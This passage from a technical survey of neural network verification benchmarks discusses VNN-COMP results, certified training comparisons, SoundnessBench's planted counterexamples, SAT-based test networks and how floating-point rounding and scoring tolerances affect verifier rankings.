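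König and colleagues conclude that verifiers complement one another and that users could benefit from running several in parallel. The gains they measured were modest. With half an hour each, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 MNIST instances, 18 more than VeriNet alone solved in an hour. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain from combining Neurify and VeriNet was 48 instances.

Some of the differences between tools come from which files they can read, and have little to do with their algorithms. Neurify accepts images stored as arrays with two or four dimensions, and most of the MNIST instances it failed on had three. On CIFAR-10, every CPU-based tool failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances with an error other than running out of time or memory. All the networks were ONNX files, which these tools should in principle have been able to read.

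The CIFAR-10 results also provide little evidence of how well the tools prove properties. Of the 2,364 instances that at least one graphics-card tool solved, 2,262 were sat, so BaDNB's lead is mostly in finding counterexamples. On MNIST, most answers were unsat. The study could not settle every disagreement between tools, because some tools did not return counterexamples by default. It counted the unsettled instances as unsat.

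The ranking also depends on ε. König and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight other values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04. On MNIST, Marabou did poorly at small values but became competitive at large ones. Over all nine values, it had the largest marginal contribution of the CPU-based tools, 784 instances, although VeriNet solved far more in total. A benchmark author who picks a single ε can therefore unintentionally favor one tool.

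The tools in this study are several years old, so its ranking is out of date. Its main finding may still apply, but newer evidence can be hard to interpret. In the 2026 competition, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, reported 123. ACT may be a lower-ranked tool with a special strength, or some of its proofs may be wrong. Errors could have gone undetected because the proposers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and the organizers recorded ten incorrect answers from ACT on other benchmarks.

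### safeNLP: comparable tasks for language

Marco Casadio and three colleagues built the safeNLP benchmark because researchers in language verification had trouble comparing even the problems they studied. Their description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, cites nine earlier studies that used parts of a common procedure in different ways, which made the results difficult to compare or audit.

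The procedure starts with sentences in two classes. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small network learns to classify the embeddings. To create a property, the researchers take a sentence from the positive class and generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters, changing words or rephrasing it. They compute the embeddings of all the variants and find the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the positive class.

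Each step involves choices, such as which language model to use and how to alter the sentences. Casadio and colleagues wrote a program in which a researcher can change one component and keep the others fixed. The most common dataset in earlier work consisted of film reviews, which have no clear connection to safety. Their benchmark, safeNLP, instead uses medical queries to chatbots and questions about whether a chatbot is human.

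The published benchmark fixes all these choices, so every verifier receives the same 1,080 boxes and their results can be compared. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck both solved all of them, finding 418 properties true and 662 false. The proofs cover only a small part of a language system. Each classifier has 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, and the language model that produces the embeddings is outside the verified network. The guarantee covers a new paraphrase only if its embedding falls inside the box, and a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

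### Retraining networks under common settings

Comparisons between networks can be as unreliable as comparisons between verifiers. Certified training methods produce networks whose robustness is easier to prove. Their main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the network gives the right answer under every permitted perturbation. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network.

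In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found that researchers often copied results for competing methods from earlier papers, even when the verifier and time limit differed, because retraining took so much computation. Researchers had also tuned older methods too little. Mao and colleagues implemented the methods in one library, trained them all on the same network architecture, tuned them systematically and checked the resulting networks with the same verifier.

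Their baseline is IBP, an older training method that uses the interval arithmetic described in the first section. The table compares IBP's certified accuracy, in percent, with that of the best of four newer methods.

| Images and ε | IBP, published | IBP, retrained | Best newer, published | Best newer, retrained | Lead, published | Lead, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.26 | 98.39 | 98.52 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
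| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 93.62 | 93.95 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 63.24 | 64.41 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 35.44 | 35.41 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 | 19.82 | 26.09 | 27.73 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

In the published results for MNIST at 0.3, IBP left 8.15% more images without a proof than the best newer method. After retraining, it left only 2.48% more, a difference of 15 of the 10,000 test images. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the remaining difference is 13 images. But the newer methods kept most of their much larger leads at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, so the improvements there are real.

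Mao and colleagues also found errors in earlier code for batch normalization. When a program processed a batch in several parts to save memory, it used the statistics of each part instead of those of the whole batch. In other cases, the statistics changed more than once within a training step. The researchers say people could find such errors only by reading the code carefully, which most don't have time to do. They published their own code and trained networks.

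They also trained six networks by different methods for MNIST at 0.3 and counted how many of them had a proof for each test image. For 452 images, none of the six had a proof. If the networks' failures were independent, there would be practically no such images. Some images are evidently hard for every method, so adding networks to a benchmark without changing the images adds less variety than the number of networks suggests.

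Training for provable robustness usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. A method's settings control this trade-off, and researchers normally report only one compromise. CTBench did the same, often favoring certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) questioned this practice in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They used 300 training runs per method and benchmark to search for each method's best achievable combinations of certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images.

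For nearly every published result, the search found a better combination using the same method. Older methods improved too. CROWN-IBP, an early refinement of IBP, gained almost six percentage points in accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. At 8/255 all the methods performed similarly, and each was best for some trade-off.

The team also tested the effect of tuning a method on the same images used to evaluate it, a common practice that they call clearly problematic. Their main experiment followed this practice to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, and every method did worse. Published certified accuracies therefore probably overestimate certified accuracy on new images, though the proofs for individual test images remain valid.

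### Too easy and too hard

SuperSimple is a tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds, with no branching. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it to help identify benchmarks that no longer distinguish between modern tools. In 2026 it solved 1,551 of the competition's 3,373 regular instances (46%), which gives an idea of how many are easy.

That figure depends partly on safeNLP, which accounts for 823 of the solved instances. On the other 23 benchmarks combined, SuperSimple solved 32%. It also found nearly twice as many counterexamples as proofs, so much of its success came from easy refutations. The malbeware benchmark, which concerns malware classifiers, is plainly too easy, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances.

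Benchmarks can also stop distinguishing the best tools while remaining hard for a basic one. Nine verifiers solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances, but SuperSimple solved only 15. By 2026, α,β-CROWN had solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so no verifier could solve more there. It left 209 instances unsolved in total, 190 of them in five image-classifier benchmarks.

Some verification problems on newly trained networks are still hard. Kaulen trained six robust image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Only 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5%) timed out, but they used 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

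Timeouts can make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Kaulen compared a CIFAR-10 network with a wider version of it at ε = 2/255. The verifier proved robustness for 66.04% of images with the standard network and timed out on 6.58%, so the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wide network, the figures were 60.28% and 14.33%, giving a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower.

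The Challenging Certified Training benchmark samples its instances by difficulty. For each network, Kaulen chose two instances that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer, and three that timed out. This range can make the benchmark useful for measuring improvement for longer than one with only easy or only unsolved instances. However, it measures difficulty with only one verifier.

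### ReluSplitter: harder versions of old instances

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many existing benchmark instances are too easy or too hard and that the networks lack variety. Their program, ReluSplitter, takes a network and a property and builds a network that computes the same function but is harder to verify.

ReluSplitter replaces stable neurons with unstable ones. A ReLU neuron is stable if its input stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the permitted range, so a verifier can treat it as linear and never has to split on it.

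A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is z. For every z,

z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

At z = 1 the right-hand side is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, and at z = 3 it is 1 − 0 + 2 = 3. The output is unchanged, but both new neurons switch phase at z = 2. The verifier now has to approximate or split two neurons where it previously had an exact linear formula.

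The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances, some original and some altered, based on ACAS Xu and three older sets of image networks. The altered instances have three times the original time limit. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck still solved all 120, so the benchmark doesn't separate them. It does separate the weaker tools, with NeuralSAT solving 108, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52.

This approach lets researchers increase the difficulty without changing the property or training a new network, but the added difficulty is artificial. A developer could write a preprocessing step that recognizes the added neurons and merges them again, which would improve the tool's score but might not help with ordinary networks.

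### What the tasks represent

König and colleagues call their 79 networks representative because the networks come from the verification literature. This makes them representative of the networks researchers verify, which may differ from the ones companies deploy.

The competition has a wider range of applications, but most of its tasks still check a similar property. Going by the proposers' descriptions, at least 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks check whether a network keeps its answer for inputs close to an example. These 11 contain 2,227 instances, about two thirds of the regular track, and nearly half of the 2,227 come from safeNLP. Some of the permitted changes are extremely small. MetaRoom tests image recognition when a camera moves, and its proposers give a movement of 0.01 millimeters and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees as examples. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 MetaRoom instances,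 but changes this small don't show whether a robot would recognize objects as it crosses a room.

Other benchmarks include broader properties. Those in cersyve, for example, must hold over a control system's entire bounded state space. A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins covers networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Besides robustness, it tests whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a measurement changes and whether it stays within an expected range.

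A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition's overview is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved. Replacing small networks with larger ones would not automatically make a benchmark harder or more realistic.

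None of the regular benchmarks concerns the text that a large language model generates. But research can move ahead of the benchmarks, so they are not a reliable guide to the limits of verification. For example, the NeuralSAT team lists a 2026 paper called *ZonoGPT* on methods for verifying large GPT models.

### The case for small, stable benchmarks

A benchmark that everyone can solve is still useful for finding bugs. If a new version of a verifier gives a wrong answer on ACAS Xu, its developers can detect the error within hours and investigate it on a network with only 300 neurons. Small networks are also convenient for trying out new features of a query language. Two of the four benchmarks that the 2026 competition offered only in VNN-LIB 2.0 use ACAS Xu networks.

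Fixed benchmarks also help researchers measure progress. If the tasks change every year, a higher score may come from easier tasks. With a fixed set, researchers can attribute the change to tools, settings and hardware. However, developers can tune their tools to the known instances, so a fixed set works best alongside new instances.

Another argument, from Kaulen and colleagues, is that fair evaluations of certified training require so much computing power that they may exclude groups without large facilities. They found that cutting the verifier's time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change which combinations of accuracies came out best. For one training method, the shorter limit reduced verification time at ε = 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

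## Tests of verifiers on problems with known answers

A wrong answer on ACAS Xu is easy to notice because several verifiers have solved every instance. On harder benchmarks, one tool may report proofs where all the others time out, so there are no other results to check its answers against. Researchers have therefore built test problems whose correct answers they know without relying on any verifier.

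### A perfect score that was wrong

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers for the 2023 competition, and the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance. No participant found a counterexample, so the results did not contradict Marabou. Zhou and colleagues write that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

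The α,β-CROWN team selected the instances in a way that made such an error hard to detect. The team searched for violations near CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most reduces the score of the correct class. It discarded every image for which PGD found a counterexample, and every image for which a simple version of its own method could prove that no violation existed. Because of this filtering, the proposers warned that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. For a CIFAR-100 benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the same team kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help reveal such verifiers.

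ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026 calls for similar caution, though Marabou's history isn't evidence of a bug in ACT.

### How SoundnessBench hides counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues train networks to violate a property at one chosen input and to satisfy it wherever an attack is likely to search. A verifier that returns unsat for such a property is wrong, even if every other tool agrees.

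For each network, the team generates 20 random examples, each made up of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, and gives each example a random label, 0 or 1. For ten of the examples, it picks a counterexample within the permitted distance ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. When ε is 0.5, the counterexample differs from the original by 0.49 to 0.5 in every number, so it lies close to a corner of the permitted box. The other ten examples have no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume the right answer is always sat.

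The network then has to learn two conflicting things. It must misclassify the planted points, but it must correctly classify all the other inputs that PGD tries in the same boxes. Ordinary training would make the network more and more confident in its wrong answer at a planted point, which would help an attack to find it. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a penalty of the form

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

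where the two scores belong to the right and wrong classes. The penalty reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead. In one of the four settings that the team tested, this raised the average number of hidden counterexamples per network from 1.2 to 10, and in another from 0 to 5.8.

The team uses PGD to find new damaging inputs in each of 5,000 passes over the data. A network trained only on the newest inputs tends to fail again on earlier ones, so the team trains on the 300 most recent inputs for each example. When it used only the newest input, no counterexample stayed hidden.

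After training, the team attacked the networks again with a much longer PGD search and with AutoAttack, which combines several methods. It kept only the planted counterexamples that neither attack found, which were 206 of the 260 planted in 26 networks. They lie in tiny regions of the input space. In one network with ε = 0.5, changing each input by about 0.00026 was enough on average to restore the correct answer.

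### Bugs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on the benchmark, with 100 seconds per instance. The table shows the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 10 of 20 when splitting neurons, 7 when splitting inputs | Wrong assumption in the auto_LiRPA library | Yes |
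| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 10 of 20 when splitting neurons, 4 when splitting inputs | Same as α,β-CROWN | Yes |
| Marabou 2023 | Tanh | 10 of 18 | Unknown | The 2024 version gave no false proofs |
| Marabou 2023 | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 | Unknown | The 2024 version does not support these networks |

An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the values in each window. The stride is the distance the window moves each time. With a window of two values and a stride of 1, the list (a, b, c, d) gives three averages, (a + b)/2, (b + c)/2 and (c + d)/2. A stride of 2 gives only the first and last. The auto_LiRPA library treated the stride as equal to the window size. On networks where the two differed, it computed bounds for a different layer from the one in the file and gave no warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's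 developers, who corrected the code, and both verifiers adopted the correction.

Because both verifiers used this library, a user who checked α,β-CROWN's result with NeuralSAT could have received the same false proof from each.

Marabou's developers suspect an error in how it works with the quadratic programming part of the optimizer Gurobi, but nobody has confirmed this. The tool DelBugV can help locate hard-to-find bugs by shrinking the network that triggers them. It needs a failing example to start from, which SoundnessBench can provide.

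Huan Zhang, who advises the α,β-CROWN team, co-wrote the SoundnessBench paper. In this case, the connection makes the finding more credible, since it was unfavorable to Zhang's own tool.

### Passing the test without proving anything

PyRAT produced no false proofs in the study, but on the average pooling networks it also proved none of the regular instances (those without planted counterexamples). A verifier that times out on every instance cannot produce a false proof, so the absence of false proofs on these networks is no evidence that PyRAT handles average pooling correctly.

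The same applies to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on the tanh networks and vision transformers, where neither proved any regular instances. On all three problematic types of network, every verifier that proved any regular instances also gave false proofs. On the other six types, which were mostly plain ReLU networks, verifiers proved many regular instances and none of the planted ones. That is better evidence of soundness, though only for those types of layer.

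To test how sensitive the benchmark is, Zhou and colleagues added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug shrank the permitted input range and the bounds inside the network by a fixed percentage. On the four networks tested, the first false proof appeared only when the bounds shrank by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. Another bug discarded some of the new branches at each step of branch and bound, and the tools gave a false proof only when it discarded at least 38% of them.

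The team presents these results as a success because the benchmark revealed the bugs. But the results also mean that a verifier could discard a third of its branches and still pass on these networks, probably because the problems are hard. Shrinking the input range by 3% excludes the planted counterexamples, which lie within 2% of the edge, but the tools still couldn't prove the reduced problem in 100 seconds.

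### SoundnessBench in the competition

The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the version of SoundnessBench used in VNN-COMP. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks. Verifiers proved 14 properties and found valid counterexamples for at least 45 others. The test would be weaker if every instance had a counterexample, because a developer who knew this could avoid all errors by making the tool never report a property as proved.

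Most of the counterexamples are no longer well hidden. α,β-CROWN found 45, vibecheck found 39, and n2v, in third place, found 14. In the original study, most verifiers had found few or none. If a tool finds the counterexample during its initial search, its proof procedure never has to handle the instance, which then no longer tests soundness. The competition encourages this by awarding points for finding counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues anticipated the problem and recommend retraining the networks against any new attack that succeeds.

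The choice of networks is a bigger limitation. The competition version uses only fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU neurons and operations that rearrange numbers, because most verifiers support these. All the bugs in the original study involved average pooling, tanh or vision transformers, so the competition version would have caught none of them.

### SAT ReLU: logic formulas as networks

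SAT ReLU gets its ground truth from logic, so it doesn't depend on hiding anything. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and converted each one into a small ReLU network. Each formula is a list of clauses with between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables, and a solution has to make every clause true.

A formula with two variables shows how this works:

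*(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2)*

It is true when exactly one variable is true. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one neuron, which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

c1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
c2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Neuron c1 is positive only if both variables are 0, and c2 only if both are 1. The network's first output is y1 = 1 − c1 − c2, so y1 reaches 1 when the formula is true.

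The verifier, however, works with every number between 0 and 1, and a value such as 0.5 has no meaning in the formula. A second output rules such values out. Each variable x adds the amount ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The sum of these amounts is y2. The query asks for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, and such an input exists only if the formula has a solution. (The weights in Manino's files may differ, but this construction has the layout he describes, with one neuron per clause, two per variable, and two outputs.)

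With the clauses *(x1 or not x2)* and *(not x1 or x2)* added, the formula has no solution. The neurons for these clauses are ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 − x2), the same two as in the first section's example. y1 now subtracts them as well.

| x1, x2 | y1 with two clauses | y1 with four clauses | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
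| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The query is sat with two clauses, for example at (1, 0), and unsat with four. The last row shows why y2 is necessary, since without it the input (0.5, 0.5) would count as a solution to an unsatisfiable formula.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the right answer for all 100 networks. NNV and n2v found all 50 solutions but did not prove that any of the unsolvable formulas were unsolvable.

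SuperSimple proved 31 of the 50 unsolvable formulas, which is odd because it never splits a problem into branches. In the construction above, y1 can reach 1 and y2 can reach 0, but not at the same input, so correct bounds on each output separately would never rule out a solution. SuperSimple also gave 14 incorrect answers on this benchmark and none on any other. Some of its 31 proofs may have reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, perhaps because of rounding or the handling of "at least". A test with known answers checks only the verdict, and checking the reasoning would require a proof certificate.

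### NeuroCodeBench: networks as C programs

Manino also helped to create NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which instead tests software verifiers. These tools analyze program code, including how it rounds numbers, and most were not designed for neural networks. The benchmark consists of 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a property that is either safe or unsafe.

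Some of the programs compute functions of a single 32-bit number, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can establish the correct answer by trying them all. Others were built to have a known answer, including 96 based on SAT ReLU, half of them safe and half unsafe.

The team ran eight leading software verifiers with the settings their developers chose for SV-COMP 2024, the competition for software verifiers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. About a fifth of their verdicts were therefore wrong. The tools often lack full support for standard mathematical functions, so the team also tried supplying the code for these functions, but this made little difference.

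For comparison, fewer than 1% of the definite answers in VNN-COMP 2026's regular track were incorrect, excluding Agate's. The two figures aren't equivalent, because NeuroCodeBench counts every wrong verdict, while VNN-COMP counts only those that someone exposed. The software verifiers also had the harder task of accounting for every rounding step.

Manino and colleagues also looked at whether releasing a benchmark improves the tools. They report a dramatic improvement in most of them between 2023 and 2024, after the release of version 1.0, and a more moderate effect from version 2.0, released in late 2025. Public examples of wrong verdicts plausibly helped developers find bugs, but this before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the tools were changing for other reasons too. The team also tested versions of one verifier, ESBMC, going back to 2018 and found that its performance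 rose and fell, so an improvement in a single year is weak evidence of a benchmark's effect. Developers could also have improved their results on the published programs without making their tools more reliable on new ones. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has been part of SV-COMP since the 2026 edition, so future results may provide better evidence.

### Incorrect answers in VNN-COMP 2026

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the regular track. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v gave none. A dash means the results list no entry for the tool on that benchmark.

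| Tool | Incorrect answers | On SAT ReLU | On SoundnessBench | On other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 42 | – | 913 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 0 | 8 | 86 |
| nnenum | 58 | 0 | – | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT | 10 | 0 | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| CORA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These totals combine two very different failures. In a false proof, the tool reports that an unsafe network is safe. An invalid or missing counterexample is less dangerous because it is easy to detect. The verdict may even be right, if the property does fail but the tool returned the wrong input.

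The results for each benchmark sometimes show which of the two kinds of error occurred. If a property holds, an incorrect answer must be an unsupported claim of a violation, but if the property fails, the error could be of either kind.

Agate's errors look like invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reported a bug in the code that wrote counterexamples out, and Agate got no credit for any sat answer in the track. It made 661 errors on safeNLP, where 662 properties fail, and 46 on ACAS Xu, where 47 fail, as would be expected if it found nearly all the violations but wrote the counterexamples incorrectly. On NN4Sys, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, so Agate's one error there cannot have been a false proof.

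At least two of ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu were also unsupported claims of a violation, since ACT correctly refuted 46 of the 47 properties that fail. Its other seven errors are more worrying. They occurred on a distribution-shift benchmark where 64 properties hold and eight fail. ACT proved all 64 but got seven of the other eight wrong. A verifier that returns unsat too readily would produce this pattern, but so would seven invalid counterexamples. If the errors were false proofs, they would also cast doubt on ACT's 200 vision transformer proofs.

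It is less clear whether NeuralSAT gave false proofs or bad counterexamples. Of its 94 errors, 86 were on safeNLP. At least 58 of these concerned properties that fail, because NeuralSAT correctly proved all but 28 of the properties that hold, but either kind of error is possible on properties that fail. Without its errors on safeNLP and SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

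SobolBox's two errors are probably false proofs, since it answers unsat from samples. The totals don't show whether the errors by nnenum, SuperSimple, CORA and α,β-CROWN are also false proofs. Someone could classify these one by one from the published result files. Reporting false proofs separately would make the competition more useful to people who rely on unsat answers.

### Do synthetic tests predict errors on real networks?

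Zhou and colleagues defend their use of small artificial networks by comparing it to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of simple, unusual inputs. These inputs can reveal bugs even if they aren't realistic. Small networks also give verifiers a chance to finish, whereas on a large network a verifier might time out before it reveals the bug.

Marabou's record supports this argument. Marabou gave false proofs on 19 of 20 artificial vision transformer instances, and it had also given unsound proofs on the competition's vision transformers, which classify photographs. The average pooling bug also supports the argument. The faulty assumption was about a type of layer, not random data, so any real network with that type of layer could have triggered the bug.

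Doing well on a synthetic test is much weaker evidence. In 2026, NeuralSAT answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly but made 86 errors on safeNLP. Nnenum and ACT also made no errors on SAT ReLU but made 58 and 10 elsewhere. SuperSimple and CORA made errors on SAT ReLU but none on any other benchmark. A tool's SAT ReLU result was a poor guide to its errors on the other benchmarks, though eight tools are too few for a reliable correlation and the totals include invalid counterexamples.

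Benchmarks that use networks built for practical purposes can also supply known answers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,182 instances in the 2026 regular track, nearly six times as many as Zhou and colleagues planted successfully. Verifiers usually find such counterexamples in a quick initial search, before their proof procedures run. But a developer could turn off the search and run only the proof procedure on these instances, where any unsat answer would reveal a bug.

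Another approach is to check a verifier's intermediate results. ACT's developers say their tool runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the values fall within its computed bounds. In the two-neuron example, if a verifier computed an upper bound of 0.8 for h1, the input (1, 0) would expose the error because it gives h1 = 1. This check works on any network, even if nobody knows whether the property holds. It can miss bounds that are wrong only at inputs outside the sample, and it doesn't catch errors in later steps, such as a branch the verifier skipped. ACT still gave ten incorrect answers despite using this check.

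## Re-running results on other hardware and in other number formats

Checking a counterexample normally takes a single run of the network. In 2025, however, the organizers of VNN-COMP found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding affects proofs too, but the problem goes unnoticed until someone runs the network on an input where rounding causes a violation.

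### Why computers round

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of up to 24 binary digits and a power of two that sets its size. The format covers a wide range, but it has gaps that widen as the numbers grow. Neighboring numbers are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, but 2 apart just above 16,777,216. If a result falls into a gap, the computer normally rounds it to the nearest number the format can represent. A 64-bit number has 53 binary digits, which makes the gaps much smaller but doesn't remove them.

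Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010.

A single neuron in an image network may add thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software and the machine. A graphics card typically splits a long sum into parts, computes them at the same time and then combines them. Some libraries use faster methods for convolution, such as the Winograd algorithm, which replaces the plain sum with a different calculation and has larger rounding errors. The number of images a program processes at once can also change the order of addition.

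Many verifiers work with real numbers instead because their proofs rely on ordinary algebra, such as canceling terms in the two-neuron example. Roy and colleagues allow this in real-valued queries. Verifiers also merge layers and rearrange sums to save time. These steps are valid for real numbers, but rounding can make them invalid, and modeling every rounding step would make the analysis much slower.

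Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. The verifier rounds its calculations, so its bounds may be slightly wrong even for a network computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds its calculations, so it may violate a property that its exact version satisfies. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would solve only the first problem.

### SoftSign: a rising function that falls

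Manino and colleagues illustrate the second problem with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of more expensive ones:

softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

For positive x this equals 1 − 1/(x + 1), so it always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic it falls between 15 and a number about 0.000003 higher:

| Step | x = 15 | x ≈ 15.00000286 |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| x + 1, rounded to 32 bits | 16 | 16.00000381 |
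| softsign(x), exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| softsign(x), in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

The error starts in the addition. Numbers between 16 and 32 are twice as far apart as numbers between 8 and 16, so x + 1 can't be represented exactly. It lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it up here. Dividing by this rounded sum makes the result slightly too small.

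A verifier that works with real numbers will correctly answer unsat when asked to prove that SoftSign never decreases, yet the C program in Manino and colleagues' benchmark violates this property. The output drops by only 0.00000006, which few engineers would care about in isolation. Manino and colleagues argue that the whole network must be analyzed as software to find out whether such errors grow into something serious.

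### The 2025 competition scored twice

The organizers of VNN-COMP 2025 ran each submitted counterexample through the network again. Kaulen and colleagues report that the same input sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware, so a violation the verifier had found disappeared in the organizers' environment. The organizers had not seen this in earlier competitions. It can happen when an output exceeds its limit by less than the rounding error.

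The organizers published two sets of results. In the first, which determined the official ranking, a counterexample was valid only if it violated the property with zero tolerance when they ran it. In the second, a counterexample was also valid if it fell short of violating the property by up to 0.000001.

| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, small tolerance | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, small tolerance |
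|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

A tolerance of one millionth turned 433 answers from correct to incorrect and made NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking. It changed only the treatment of unsat answers. Once a near miss counted as a valid counterexample, every answer that reported the same property as proved became incorrect. The tools that submitted near misses gained no credit for them, since every tool has the same number of correct sat answers in both scorings.

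The CIFAR-100 image benchmark, which has 200 instances, shows how this worked. Under zero tolerance, the organizers credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 violations. These add up to 219 correct answers, so both tools must have earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 instances. Under the small tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs became errors. NNV lost the points it had earned for those proofs and another 150 points for each error, so its total on the benchmark fell from 1,900 to −1,140 and its score from 100 to zero.

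Nnenum overtook NNV although its own answers did not change. It gained half a point on a different benchmark, MetaRoom, because scores are relative to the best total, which fell when PyRAT lost two proofs there.

All of SobolBox's 382 additional errors were on safeNLP, where it had reported from samples that 795 of the 1,080 properties held. Five other tools had each found between 636 and 647 violations. If those violations are real, at most 444 properties can hold. Here the small tolerance probably exposed actual mistakes that the strict rule had missed.

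On MetaRoom the tolerance may have done the opposite. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for its own rounding errors, and in 2025 it ran on a CPU, where this protection is available. If this protection was switched on, the two proofs PyRAT lost may have been correct for the exact network, with counterexamples that exist only because of the tolerance. Neither scoring is therefore clearly better, and anyone citing a 2025 rank should say which scoring it comes from.

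### How a tolerance changes the problem

The two-neuron network illustrates what a tolerance does. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1 and its output y is the distance between them, so the query "y > 1" is unsat.

If the checker accepts inputs up to 0.000001 outside their limits, someone can submit x1 = 1.0000005 and x2 = 0. The output is then 1.0000005, which is above 1. If the checker applies the tolerance to the output instead, the ordinary input (1, 0) is enough, because y = 1 misses the condition by less than 0.000001. In both cases the relaxed query is sat although the original is unsat. A verifier that correctly proved the original property could lose 150 points.

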